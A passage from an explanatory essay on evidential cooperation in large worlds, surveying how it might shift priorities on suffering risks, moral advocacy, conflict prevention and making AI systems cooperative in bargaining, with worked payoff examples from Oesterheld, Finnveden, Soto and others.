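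He adds a reason based on construal level theory. Our civilization would be destroyed in all of these outcomes, so thinking about how to avoid them puts people in an abstract frame of mind. Their preferences in that state are probably a better guide to what aliens want for us than their more concrete preferences. This is weaker support, because it assumes alien minds also respond to distance as the theory describes.

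People can accept much of this without ECL. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a post from a suffering-focused perspective, suggests that people with diverse views all want to stay well away from the very worst outcomes. It also recommends working on risk factors, which are conditions that make many bad outcomes more likely. People who disagree about which catastrophe would be worst can still work together on a risk factor that contributes to all of them.

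The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes a similar case based on moral uncertainty. Preventing intense suffering is the top priority on several plausible moral views and a fairly high priority on many others, so it is a robust choice for someone who doesn't know which view is correct. Under moral uncertainty, a view counts for more if you find it more plausible, whereas under ECL it counts for more if more of the agents you correlate with hold it, even if you find it absurd.

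But Oesterheld's list of shared fears includes extinction as well as suffering, and preventing extinction can conflict with preventing suffering. If humanity survives, it may create a wonderful future, but it may also spread suffering across space. Someone who cares only about suffering could therefore see little reason to prevent extinction, though on Oesterheld's account most other agents would want her to. Agreement about what to avoid supports work on many kinds of catastrophe, not just s-risks.

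Agents may also disagree about whose suffering matters. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-loving aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. People who care only about the intelligent aliens might judge it very favorably, but he suspects that many of those who care about distant aliens at all would care about the victims too. By the same reasoning, many distant cooperators may disapprove of our civilization if it keeps mistreating animals. That would give even people who don't care much about animals a reason to help them. The case is weaker for smaller and stranger minds. Oesterheld isn't sure what he would count as morally relevant suffering in insects, so he can hardly expect distant agents to agree about it.

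### How much would others give up to prevent suffering?

Two agents can agree that suffering is bad and still disagree about what to do. The FRI talk gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Preventing this suffering seems valuable under all plausible moral views, but they may differ on how valuable it is. Many people think it is more important to make sure the future flourishes.

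Whether an agent would join in depends on how strongly she cares about suffering. Suppose she gives 80% of her weight to her own vision of the future and 20% to reducing suffering, and can produce one unit of either with the same effort. She values a unit of her vision four times as much, so she should work on suffering only if ECL makes that work more than four times as valuable. If ten times as many agents share the concern and *r* is ⅓, she is exactly indifferent. If a hundred times as many share it, even an *r* of 0.1 is enough. An agent who gives suffering only 1% of her weight would need a factor above 99. Agents like her may see suffering as bad, but most combinations in the table give them no reason to work on reducing it, so counting them among those who share your concern overstates *n*.

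The gain also depends on how much power these agents have. Jim Buhler, who doubts that ECL should change people's priorities, suggests in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023) that civilizations with suffering-focused values are at a disadvantage in settling space. They have to give up some expansion to avoid causing suffering, while civilizations that only want to create good things can ignore it. If ten times as many agents share your concern but have only four times as much power, Finnveden's fivefold gain falls to 4 × ½ = 2.

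This disadvantage should be small for agents who dislike suffering but would accept some of it to expand. But those agents would probably also give up less to reduce suffering elsewhere. A patient civilization might avoid the problem by expanding first and reducing suffering later, as long as its values didn't change in the meantime.

Oesterheld's suffering reducer illustrates another limit. Once a civilization has prevented nearly all of its suffering, its remaining resources would do more good creating the complicated future its own people want, particularly since few other civilizations would know how to create it. The asymmetry is therefore a better reason to deal with suffering first than to give up on creating good futures.

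Even if ECL multiplies the value of reducing s-risks by a large factor, a person's top priority may not change. According to the *Beginner's guide*, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes reducing them less valuable on some moral views. Suppose an upside-focused person thinks a year of her work on extinction risks is worth a hundred times as much as a year on s-risks. If ECL makes the s-risk work five times as valuable, the extinction work is still worth twenty times as much. The guide also suggests that s-risks may be easier to reduce than other long-term problems are to solve, though it calls this unclear. Her estimate of how much she could achieve may affect her priorities more than ECL does.

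### What changes for people who already focus on suffering?

Oesterheld thinks that work on making AI failures less harmful, if motivated by ECL, would focus less on suffering than FRI's earlier work did. A cooperator has to consider everything that other cooperators want to avoid, and some of that involves little suffering. He also thinks that avoiding terrible outcomes may be easier than getting AI systems to pursue human values fully, but says that researchers had found it difficult to do any concrete work on avoiding them. He concludes that the approach deserves more research but is "not likely to be a top intervention."

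Whether a person should give suffering more or less weight depends on how much she already gives it. Suppose cooperators on average give suffering 40% of their total weight, and ECL leads each person to count this average equally with her own values. Someone who cares only about suffering would then lower its weight from 100% to 70%, while someone who gives it 10% would raise that to 25%. Nobody knows the real average, so a person with moderate views can't tell whether she should give suffering more weight or less.

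A suffering-focused person who now gives less weight to reducing suffering may still do best to work on it. Suppose the other 30% of their weight is spread over a hundred visions of the future, at 0.3% each. Reducing suffering is still a much higher priority than working on any one of those visions. Only projects that advance many of them at once, or unusually good opportunities like the happy society in Oesterheld's example, would take priority over it.

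She may have to give up some of her methods, though. Gloor notes in CLR's introduction that ECL could turn some projects from beneficial to harmful. Suppose she could reduce expected suffering by 1 unit by delaying the settlement of space, at a loss of 20 units to people who want a large, flourishing future. By her own values alone, she should do it. If she gives their values 10% as much weight, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and she should look for another way to reduce suffering, such as trying to make space settlement safer.

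The most realistic change for an upside-focused person may be to add precautions to her existing work. The *Beginner's guide* warns that aligning AI systems with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, though an AI safety researcher who wants humanity to survive might assume that alignment would prevent them too. If she could make the worst failures much less likely with a few extra weeks of work, ECL gives her a reason to do it, even if she would never make s-risks her main concern.

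Suffering-focused and upside-focused people could both fool themselves in the way Gloor describes in CLR's second post. A suffering-focused person may adopt the rule "work on what everybody agrees is bad" because it favors the cause she already had. An upside-focused person may prefer "keep humanity's options open" for the same kind of reason. Either could check for this by applying the rule to a case where it conflicts with their own priorities. For the suffering-focused person, that would be preventing an extinction that involved little suffering.

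The skeptics' objections apply to both groups. Jim wrote his post in response to s-risk researchers who had argued for changing their priorities because of ECL. If he or DiGiovanni is right, ECL gives people who work on s-risks no reason to put more weight on other goals, and it gives everyone else no new reason to work on s-risks.

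## Should people still promote their own moral views?

Someone who cares about suffering more than most people do can try to win others over as well as reduce suffering herself. If she succeeds, she may influence far more resources than she will ever own. Oesterheld accepts that advocacy can be effective for people whose views differ greatly from everyone else's. But he thinks ECL should change what they advocate, because agents elsewhere are deciding whether to campaign for the opposite.

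He compares this to a tug-of-war. A society gives some weight to suffering, happiness, nature, art, freedom and many other things, and different groups pull these weights in different directions. Suppose she lives in a society with an average concern for suffering and pulls it toward more concern, at the expense of nature and happiness. Her decision is evidence that people who care less than average about suffering are pulling their own societies the other way. She loses elsewhere what she gains on Earth, and both sides have spent effort they could have used for something better.

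Finnveden describes a similar choice with two factions. A supporter of faction A can fight faction B for influence, or she can work on something both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. If she stops fighting, A probably loses some influence on her planet. But her choice is evidence that B's supporters on other planets have stopped fighting A, so A gains influence there. Both factions also benefit from the extra work on their shared goal.

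Doubts about such campaigns predate ECL. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considered attempts to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors. He found the idea far-fetched, but he mainly objected that success wouldn't be particularly desirable.

### How strong must the correlation be?

Finnveden argues only for the direction of the effect. Its size depends on the correlation ratio. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose factions A and B have equally many supporters across the universe. Each supporter can spend a year on advocacy, which moves 10 units of value from the other faction to her own, or on a shared good, which gives each faction 6 units. Without ECL, she should choose advocacy, because her faction gains 10 units instead of 6.

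Now let *r* be the correlation ratio. For every like-minded supporter who makes the same choice because of this correlation, she should expect *r* supporters of the other faction to make the analogous choice. If she chooses advocacy, A wins 10 units and loses 10*r*, so advocacy is worth 10(1 − *r*). If she chooses the shared good, A gets 6 units from its own supporters and 6*r* from B's, or 6(1 + *r*) in total. The shared good is better when

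6(1 + *r*) > 10(1 − *r*), or *r* > 0.25.

| Correlation ratio (*r*) | Advocacy | Shared good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 |

The two sides cancel out completely only when *r* is 1, meaning you correlate with your opponents as closely as with your allies. Otherwise, Oesterheld's picture of opponents offsetting your efforts is too strong. If *r* is 0.1, Finnveden's minimum for upside-focused and downside-focused people, she should keep campaigning. If it is ⅓, his rough figure for alien civilizations, she should switch to the shared good, which is then worth 8 units, compared with about 6.7 for advocacy. If DiGiovanni is right that *r* is close to zero, ECL has almost no bearing on whether people should promote their own moral views.

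The quality of the alternative also matters. At a ratio of 0.1, the shared good has to give each side at least 82% of what advocacy would win, compared with at least 50% at a ratio of ⅓.

The number of opponents also matters. If B has four times as many supporters as A, their choices together count four times as much. At a ratio of 0.1, advocacy is then worth 6 units, compared with 8.4 for the shared good. People with rare values often have the most to gain from persuading others, since nearly everyone around them disagrees, but under ECL they also have the largest number of correlated opponents.

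The post *Considerations for growing the pie* compares increasing the total available to everyone with increasing one's own side's share. It presents our correlation with distant aliens as another reason to increase the total, and says this reason may be very strong, though its strength is unknown. A reader objects in a comment that the winners in real life are often people who praise growing the pie while arranging to take most of it.

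This is a good reason to check whether a shared good will stay shared. If B's supporters can seize it, it isn't worth 6 units to A. If the benefits are secure, though, the calculation holds even when B's supporters on Earth keep campaigning. It already counts the influence A gives up on Earth, and the gains that make up for that loss come from far away.

### When advocacy isn't a tug-of-war

Oesterheld makes an exception for societies whose values are far from the average of what cooperators want for distant places. He thinks it may be somewhat beneficial for everyone in such a society to move its values toward that average.

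Suppose cooperators on average give suffering 40% of the total weight, while one society gives it 5% and another 75%. The first society misses easy opportunities to relieve suffering, and the second misses easy opportunities to create happiness or art. If cooperators in both societies try to move the weight toward 40%, people with very different values can gain. But someone who personally favors 90% has to stop pushing for more once her society reaches 40%. She may also be tempted to think the average is close to her own view.

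Persuasion can also benefit people besides the persuader. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on how groups with conflicting values can bargain instead of fighting, gives the example of a campaigner against the death penalty. If she convinces people with facts and sound arguments, she not only moves support from one side to the other but also leaves them better informed, which most of them would welcome. They would be less happy to learn that she had changed their minds with deceptive images or ominous music.

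Suppose that in the invented example, honest argument still moves 10 units from B to A, but also gives each faction 2 units because people understand the question better. Advocacy is then worth 10(1 − *r*) + 2(1 + *r*), and the shared good is better only when *r* is above about 0.43. Manipulation doesn't benefit both sides in this way, and under ECL, choosing to manipulate people is evidence that correlated opponents do so too.

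People can promote their values through the advice they give, not only by campaigning. In CLR's introduction to the subject, Gloor considers an influential person whom others ask for advice. She could discourage them from working on anything unimportant by her own values, or give the advice that would be best for the values of all cooperators. He thinks ECL is a strong reason to do the second, even if she has to study unfamiliar value systems.

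### What would other cooperators want us to value?

Some changes in people's values would please agents on opposing sides of many moral disagreements. Oesterheld's first example is what the philosopher Peter Singer calls the expanding circle of moral concern. Most people care much more about themselves, their families and their compatriots than about anyone else. An altruistic outsider has no special attachment to these people, and so would prefer us to care about everyone more equally.

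Distant cooperators are outsiders to all of us. If they prefer one of our countries to another, they must have some impartial reason, such as how well each treats its inhabitants. Oesterheld therefore suggests making people care less about particular nations for their own sake. He applies the same reasoning to intrinsic preferences for one's own race or species, or for minds made of a particular material. He doesn't object to favoring a country for impartial reasons, as when someone who cares about the welfare of gay people prefers Sweden to Iran. But he notes that if nationalists were really moved by impartial reasons, they would often have to conclude that another country was best.

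If cooperators mainly want distant societies to be kind, as a few psychological studies tentatively suggest, it would also be good to encourage people here to value kindness more. Oesterheld thinks the evidence is currently too weak for this to affect our actions much.

He is less hesitant about promoting consequentialism. Distant agents can care about whether we follow moral rules, but they care about it as an outcome. Suppose someone could prevent a hundred lies by telling one. She would refuse if she followed a strict rule against lying, but an agent in another galaxy who wants as little lying as possible would want her to tell the lie.

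Oesterheld also points out that most donations go to charities that achieve much less than the best ones. He suggests spreading movements like effective altruism, potentially regardless of whether people use them to pursue happiness, knowledge or something else. This suggestion needs an exception, which he doesn't state, for goals that most cooperators dislike, since people who become better at achieving those goals are worse for the cooperators.

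He also suggests promoting moral pluralism, because the compromise utility function contains many concerns, while people who think hard about ethics often settle on just one theory. Imagine that Ann cares only about art and Ben only about relieving pain. Ann could produce 1 unit of art or 3 units of pain relief, and Ben could produce 1 unit of pain relief or 3 units of art. If they pursue their own goals, they produce 1 unit of art and 1 unit of pain relief. If both cared equally about art and pain relief, Ann would relieve pain and Ben would make art, and they would produce 3 units of each. That is better for cooperators elsewhere who value either.

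Oesterheld finds this uncomfortable, since he is mainly a utilitarian himself and sympathizes with holding a single theory. But he says it may matter less than it seems, because utilitarians often argue that their theory already supports many other moral ideas. For example, money does more for a poor person's happiness than for a rich person's, so utilitarians tend to favor a fairly equal distribution. Many critics, however, argue that utilitarianism conflicts with common intuitions about equality, killing and justice. If they are right, making utilitarians pluralists would change more.

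### Is it good to make people think more about ethics?

Oesterheld guesses that many more agents want societies to act on carefully considered values than on unconsidered ones. Agents who haven't settled on a moral view have particular reason to want this. Oesterheld, for example, would benefit if more people worked on questions he is unsure about, such as insect suffering and how ethics should deal with infinities.

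His main evidence is that humans think about morality and engage with each other's moral views. He isn't sure that evolution would favor this elsewhere, because people who change their moral views may seem unreliable or disloyal.

He also suspects that fewer people would support reflection if they reflected on it. Many probably favor open debate partly because they expect their own side to win. They can't all be right, and those who found out that they would lose might stop wanting the debate. Moral discussion could also polarize people instead of bringing them closer to what cooperators want.

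Gloor takes nearly the opposite view in CLR's second post. Among the measures that would benefit many value systems, he lists encouraging people who are undecided about ethics to follow the multiverse-wide compromise "rather than waste time with ethical deliberation." This makes sense if the compromise is impartial, because a person's own conclusions then make up only a tiny part of the values she acts on. But if others' values deserve only a tenth as much weight as her own, Finnveden's minimum, her conclusions still matter a great deal. Her decision to stop deliberating would also be evidence that undecided agents elsewhere stop too, so fewer people would be thinking about problems like insect suffering.

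### Are liberal values more widely shared?

Oesterheld's most politically contentious suggestion is that cooperators should promote care and fairness, because he thinks these concerns are universalist and concerns about loyalty, authority and sanctity are not. The categories come from moral foundations theory, by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, which divides morality into these five concerns. According to Haidt and his colleagues, liberals emphasize mainly care and fairness, while social conservatives value all five.

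His reason is that two people may both value authority but recognize different authorities, so neither gains when the other's society becomes more obedient. He quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argued in 2013 that American social conservatives respect the authorities of their own tribe rather than authority in general. For example, they had persistently questioned whether Barack Obama was a legitimate president, and they didn't think Iranians owed loyalty to Iran's government.

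On this account, we can't serve a distant conservative's values by making people here more loyal or obedient unless our authorities happen to be the right ones. Oesterheld adds that doing so might even be bad by the conservative's values, since American social conservatives dislike Islam and loyalty to its authorities even more than American liberals do. This second claim is weaker, because religious groups on Earth compete with each other, while a conservative in another galaxy has no rivalry with any of them and may not care which one we obey.

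He mentions several exceptions to the general pattern:

- A Christian conservative may want children to obey their parents even if the parents are Muslims or aliens.
- Someone who regards untouched nature as sacred may feel the same about nature on other planets, though Oesterheld suspects that she would find many alien habitats slimy and full of scary animals.
- The wish to preserve other cultures' heritage also reaches beyond a person's own group.
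- Fairness divides people too. A progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian may think it unfair to redistribute wealth. Still, nearly everyone recognizes many other kinds of unfairness.

Care can be just as tribal as loyalty. A parent may care deeply for her own child and do nothing for a stranger's child, and distant cooperators gain little from that kind of care. Oesterheld's argument for expanding the circle of concern assumes that most people's care is local in this way. Promoting care therefore helps other cooperators only if people extend it to outsiders. The passage he quotes from Greene is about American conservatives and doesn't show whether liberals' care extends to outsiders.

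The theory's five categories are also open to dispute. Haidt and Joseph acknowledge that other values, such as liberty, may belong among the foundations, and Oesterheld lists several competing classifications, including one with only two dimensions. But he uses the theory only as an illustration, and his argument doesn't really depend on it. The test is whether an agent who has never heard of our countries, religions or parties would be pleased if people here held a certain value more strongly. Relief of severe pain probably passes and respect for parents might too, while devotion to a particular flag probably fails, as might a specific view about taxes. So liberal and conservative morality each contain both shared and unshared values.

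Oesterheld also favors promoting liberal values because few potential cooperators on Earth are conservative, though the scarcity of conservatives may reflect who happened to take an interest in ECL first.

### Is preference utilitarianism a good substitute?

Instead of promoting separate values, one could promote preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Oesterheld describes his compromise utility function as essentially a form of this view, applied to the whole multiverse. People persuaded of this multiverse-wide version might therefore act much as cooperators would, even if they never accepted the decision theory behind cooperation.

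ECL gives weight only to the preferences of other cooperators, whereas preference utilitarians might include every sentient being, or every being with preferences of any kind. Suppose a planet has a billion insects for each person, and an insect's preferences count for a millionth as much as a person's. The insects' preferences would then have a thousand times as much total weight as the people's. If preference utilitarians counted only species similar to humans, they would probably agree with cooperators much more often.

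ECL and preference utilitarianism also weight preferences differently. Most preference utilitarians would give a millionaire and a beggar equal consideration, but under ECL everyone has to gain from taking part. Suppose the two have unrelated goals, pool their money, and spend half on each person's goals. The beggar gains enormously, but the millionaire loses nearly half of what she could have spent on her own goals, so she has no reason to join. Oesterheld therefore expects a compromise to give people weight in proportion to their power, and he acknowledges that most people would consider this unethical.

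Such converts would also have no reason to spread ECL, which Oesterheld considers one of the more promising things to do. He concludes that promoting preference utilitarianism is unlikely to be a top priority, though he would look for ways to do it that take very few resources.

The substitute, promoting preference utilitarianism, has a further drawback if ECL turns out to be wrong. A cooperator who found this out could go back to pursuing her own values, but the people she had converted would have no reason to give up preference utilitarianism. She would have spent her effort promoting a view she may not share.

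### Which values should gain power?

Even if humanity survives and stays in control of its future, how good that future is could depend on whose values determine how the resources within our reach are used. Finnveden thinks ECL generally makes it better to empower universe-wide values, as long as the people who hold them can also reason well about decision theory. This helps distant cooperators who share those values, and it could later help others too. If people with those values are still in power in the far future and conclude that ECL works, they will have reason to benefit other universe-wide values.

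It should therefore matter less to you which of these values wins. Suppose a future in which people pursue your values is worth 100 units to you, and one in which they pursue a rival's universe-wide values was worth nothing to you before you heard of ECL. If you now give the rival's values 10% as much weight as your own, a victory for your side is 90 units better than a victory for the rival, instead of 100. That change is modest, but a victory for the rival is now also 10 units better than a future in which nobody pursues any universe-wide values.

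Finnveden doesn't think this currently affects many decisions. He doesn't see competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, as mainly a conflict between universe-wide values. His opinions about these contests depend mostly on who is more likely to cause a catastrophe along the way, but also on who is more likely to help create a society with reasonably impartial values and enough philosophical skill to act on the best version of them.

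ECL matters more for someone who was determined to spread one particular theory, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, or to gain power in order to do good. Finnveden thinks such a person should become somewhat more welcoming toward other universe-wide values. *Considerations for growing the pie* adds that a person who sought power to serve the compromise rather than her own preferences would avoid the decision-theoretic objection. She would still have to worry about being wrong and about losing the support of people who don't want her in charge.

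Even without ECL, Finnveden wouldn't make promoting highly specific values a high priority. He finds it more promising to change how people behave in the near term, or to promote good principles for thinking about ethics. The case for either doesn't depend much on whether ECL favors widely shared values over idiosyncratic ones.

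## Does preventing conflict become a higher priority?

Most people already want to prevent wars. ECL adds a reason that applies even to someone who cares about neither side of a dispute. If both sides' values are common elsewhere in the universe, a costly fight on Earth is bad by the values of two large groups of distant agents, and an outsider who helps settle it benefits both groups. Oesterheld therefore recommends promoting causal cooperation, which is ordinary cooperation, such as treaties or bargains, between parties who can affect each other. His paper's abstract lists this as one of four practical recommendations.

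The parties to a conflict don't have to accept ECL. Oesterheld has in mind people who find correlated decisions and the multiverse too speculative to act on. An outsider can still help them reach an agreement for their own reasons, though she can't use ECL to persuade them.

### Why would an outsider make peace?

Oesterheld works through a dispute between two abstract players. To make it concrete, suppose that naturalists and builders share a planet. Naturalists want as much untouched nature as possible, wherever it is, and builders want as many thriving cities as possible. Each group can cooperate by bargaining over land, or defect by seizing whatever it can. The naturalists' payoff is listed first.

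| | Builders cooperate | Builders defect |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalists cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Naturalists defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which works like the donation game with only two players. Each group gets 1 unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

An outsider who cares only about art would see no value in any of the four outcomes, so without ECL she would not try to bring any of them about. Oesterheld assumes that the two groups' values are equally common in the universe and that no other values are at stake. Under these assumptions, if the outsider accepts ECL, she should rank the outcomes by the sum of the two groups' payoffs.

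| | Builders cooperate | Builders defect |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalists cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Naturalists defect | 3 | 2 |

Each group that switches from defecting to cooperating adds 1 unit to the total. So she has a reason to lobby either group, even if she can't influence the other.

She still has to decide how much art to give up for this. If she gives each group's values a tenth of the weight of her own, moving both groups from defection to cooperation is worth 0.2 units to her, and she should mediate only if doing so sets her art back by less than that. In a dispute with stakes a thousand times as high, the same change would be worth 200 units. So ECL is most likely to change an outsider's priorities when a conflict is very large or when she can help very easily.

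Many conflicts on Earth don't fit the example, because the parties are fighting over something that distant agents don't want. Distant agents don't care which of two countries owns a particular valley, so ECL adds no weight to either country's claim. They may still care about the deaths and suffering a war over it would cause. If so, ECL gives an outsider a reason to prevent the war, but not to find a settlement that gives each country as much of the valley as possible.

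### What if only one side accepts ECL?

Oesterheld next supposes that one player adopts ECL while the other has never heard of it. If the naturalists adopt it, they should count the builders' payoffs as well as their own, because builders elsewhere are as common as naturalists. The builders' payoffs stay the same.

| | Builders cooperate | Builders defect |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalists cooperate | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
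| Naturalists defect | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

The naturalists now do better by cooperating, whatever the builders do, but the builders still do better by defecting. If the groups meet only once, the naturalists will cooperate and the builders will take advantage of them. The naturalists then get nothing by their original values, whereas they would have gotten 1 unit if both groups had fought. They accept this because their restraint is evidence that builders on other planets who accept ECL show similar restraint toward naturalists there.

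This result depends on giving the other side's values full weight. When the naturalists cooperate, they give up 1 unit and the builders gain 2, so the naturalists should cooperate only if the builders' values deserve more than half as much weight as their own. Finnveden's rough figure of 45% for alien civilizations is just below that threshold, and his minimum of 10% for other humans is far below it.

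This threshold doesn't apply to the art lover, because she weights the two groups equally and gives up nothing that either wants. On Finnveden's numbers, then, ECL is more likely to give outsiders a reason to mediate than to make the parties stop fighting.

Most dealings on Earth are also repeated. Oesterheld points out that if the naturalists cooperate unconditionally, the builders' best strategy is to keep defecting. The naturalists then get an outcome worth 3 to them in every round, although mutual cooperation would be worth 4. So even though the naturalists always want correlated agents elsewhere to cooperate, he suggests that they might punish defection to some extent, as successful players do in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

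For example, the naturalists could cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever the builders did in the round before. Builders who always defect would get 3 units once and 1 unit in each later round, while builders who always cooperate would get 2 units every time. From the third round on, the cooperative builders would have the higher total.

But punishing is harder for people who accept ECL. In the original game, a group that responds to defection by defecting gets 1 unit instead of 0, so it loses nothing by punishing. Under the new payoffs, the naturalists get only 2 from a round in which both groups defect, compared with 3 if they let the builders exploit them. Each round of punishment is worthwhile only if it leads to more than one additional round of mutual cooperation. The builders may realize this and doubt that the naturalists will keep punishing them. Oesterheld notes that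 game theorists have hardly studied games with these payoffs, and he leaves open which strategy is best.

### When could peacemaking do harm?

In the example, it is better for one group to cooperate than for neither to, since the total is 3 units instead of 2. Oesterheld warns that the opposite is true in some similar games. Suppose a group that holds back while the other attacks loses 2 units instead of breaking even, perhaps because the attackers destroy what they can't take. One-sided cooperation is then worth −2 + 3 = 1 unit in total, while mutual defection is still worth 2 and mutual cooperation 4.

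If the outsider persuades the naturalists to disarm but fails to persuade the builders, she has done more harm than good. Let *q* be the probability that the builders follow the naturalists' example. She should then expect a total of

4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*,

which is above 2 only when *q* is more than ⅓. If she doubts that the builders will follow, she could instead propose that both groups disarm in small steps, each of which the other can check.

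An agreement can also hurt people who aren't part of it. For example, two countries might settle their differences by dividing a third between them. Oesterheld recommends promoting causal cooperation only if it doesn't harm another group of cooperators, and he gives a less obvious example of such harm.

Multiverse-wide cooperation could count against peace between nuclear powers, even though presumably almost nobody wants a nuclear war. Suppose humanity survived a nuclear winter and quickly recovered. The survivors might have lived through months of violence and had to use violence themselves. Even after restoring order, they and their descendants might care less about cruelty to animals, criminals or the poor. If agents with such values are common enough in the universe and want other societies to share them, cooperators should sabotage peace between nuclear powers.

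Oesterheld doesn't find this conclusion very plausible. It depends on more assumptions than most arguments about what to do, and some of them are unlikely. Hardship might instead make people more compassionate. He also expects that survivors would become more tribal, and few distant agents would share loyalties to particular tribes on Earth. Even if some distant agents approved of the survivors' society, their approval would have to outweigh the objections of everyone who cares about the people killed in the war, and the example leaves those objections out.

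### Why does conflict between AI systems matter?

Advanced AI systems could become powerful enough to deal with each other, or with alien civilizations, as great powers do. Finnveden considers how people could make misaligned systems treat distant civilizations better, including ones the systems can infer exist but will never meet. One option is to prevent the systems from having values that make conflict likely, such as spite or a refusal to compromise.

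Spite could lead a system to start a war that destroys most of the resources at stake. Suppose two systems can either divide 10 units of resources equally or fight, which would leave the attacker with 3 units and the other system with nothing. An attacker that cares only about its own resources prefers the equal division, which gives it 5 units. But if it also counts every unit the other system has as a loss of half a unit, the equal division is worth only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to it. Fighting is still worth 3, so it attacks, even though this destroys 7 of the 10 units.

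A system can also start avoidable wars without being spiteful. If it would never let anyone use resources for something it considers wrong, it may reject a division that gives it more than it could win by fighting.

Finnveden also wants to prevent AI systems from making bad decisions early on, particularly in commitment races. These arise because a party can sometimes gain by being the first to commit to a tough demand. If one system irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 7 of the 10 units, the other may do best to accept 3. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, but if both make this commitment before learning what the other has done, they will fight, even though neither wanted to. In a summary of its work on such commitments, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that races might press early AI systems to adopt binding policies before they have thought of some relevant possibilities.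 Finnveden concentrates on early decisions because people can more easily influence what happens soon after they intervene.

A highly intelligent system might learn to bargain well without our help, which is a good reason not to spend much effort on teaching it negotiation. This reason applies less to preventing spite and early commitments. A spiteful system isn't making a mistake when it starts a fight, because the other side's loss is one of its goals. And if a system commits itself before it has thought things through, becoming wiser later may not help.

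It is less clear which changes would be improvements. Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists better interactions with other actors among the properties we might prefer misaligned systems to have, but calls for more analysis of which changes would be good or bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk also discusses how trying to reduce spite could achieve nothing or make things worse. The repeated game suggests that other agents could exploit a system that always gives way, so a cooperative disposition probably has to include some willingness to resist threats and punish defection.

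### How much more valuable does ECL make this work?

Without ECL, someone who doesn't share the values of aliens or misaligned AI systems has reason to care about their wars only if agents with her values are involved, or if the fighting would cause suffering or other harm she already objects to. ECL gives her a reason to care about the losses on both sides.

Finnveden's multiplier of 1.5 to 10 doesn't measure how important such work was to begin with, and it covers only cooperation with evolved aliens. He thinks including distant misaligned AI systems would at most double the value, because he expects them to be no more numerous than civilizations with evolved values and sees a weaker case for cooperating with them. He is less sure about civilizations that fit neither description. If AI systems from Earth would mainly affect those civilizations, he says, his calculation would leave out most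 of what matters.

Chi and Aldred put more emphasis on this work. They say the main practical implication of ECL is that, if we build advanced AI systems, it may be important to make them cooperative toward other value systems, whether or not they are aligned.

Their reason is that cooperativeness can benefit agents whose values we know almost nothing about. Agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer, so they want more opportunities to trade. A cooperative AI system gives them those opportunities, whatever they would trade for. Civilizations in our position might likewise make their AI systems cooperative, or do something else they expect to benefit many different values, and some of those civilizations would benefit our values by doing so.

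Whether people should give up other work for this still depends on the correlation ratio. Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among the values of all million agents. They suppose that your choice shifts each like-minded agent's chance of choosing the same way by 0.2 percentage points and everyone else's by 0.1. In expectation, your values then receive about $30 if you share and $21 if you take the $1.

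The two options are equally valuable if your influence on agents with other values is about a third as strong as your influence on like-minded ones. Chi and Aldred call the real ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position, though Chi thinks it is high enough.

### How does this work compare with alignment?

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) builds a simple model to find out whether work on cooperative AI could be a better use of additional resources than alignment work. Much of it reproduces unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. The model applies to AI systems that meet on Earth, systems that come from different planets, and systems that interact across the multiverse without any causal link.

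Each system in the model either has roughly our values or doesn't, and is either cooperative or not. Systems with our values bargain with the others, and the result lies somewhere between the best and the worst possible bargaining outcome for us:

*U* = *b* × *U*(best) + (1 − *b*) × *U*(worst),

where *b* measures how successful the bargaining is. If the best outcome is worth 100 units, the worst is worth −50, and *b* is 60%, the expected value is 60 − 20 = 40. Raising *b* by one percentage point adds 1.5 units. The wider the gap between good and bad bargaining, the more valuable cooperation becomes.

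People on Earth can influence one system. Alignment work makes that system more likely to have our values, which may improve both the best and the worst outcome and may also affect how well bargaining goes. Cooperation work can target the case where the system has our values or the case where it doesn't, and it raises only *b*, since Soto assumes that cooperation isn't valuable for its own sake. Even a misaligned system is worth making more cooperative, because systems elsewhere that share our values may have to bargain with it.

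Soto then compares the two kinds of cooperation work. Few systems are likely to share our values, so most bargaining partners will have other values, and it matters more to us how cooperative those partners are as a group. But one system also makes less difference to a larger group. If systems are equally likely to deal with any other system, whatever its values, these two effects cancel out. Let *p* be the probability that our system will have our values. The value of cooperation work is then proportional to

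- *p* × *t*₁ if it targets an aligned system, and
- (1 − *p*) × *t*₂ if it targets a misaligned one,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ measure how much a given amount of work raises the chance that the system will be cooperative. If *p* is 30% and both are equally easy to influence, work on misaligned systems is about 2.3 times as valuable. Soto's advice is to make cooperative whichever kind of system is most likely to exist.

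This changes if systems bargain mostly with others like themselves, for instance because similar minds communicate more easily. Making aligned systems cooperative would then gain some value. Soto also admits that his estimates of *b* and of the best and worst outcomes are the least supported parts of the model.

His second post adds ECL. If we work on making misaligned systems cooperative, that is evidence that other civilizations do so too. Let *c* be the share of civilizations with our values and *F* the share of AI systems with our values. Let *α* be our acausal influence on like-minded civilizations and *α*′ our influence on the rest. The additional effect on how many systems without our values are cooperative is

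*t*₂ × (1 − *p*) × [*cα* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*)*α*′].

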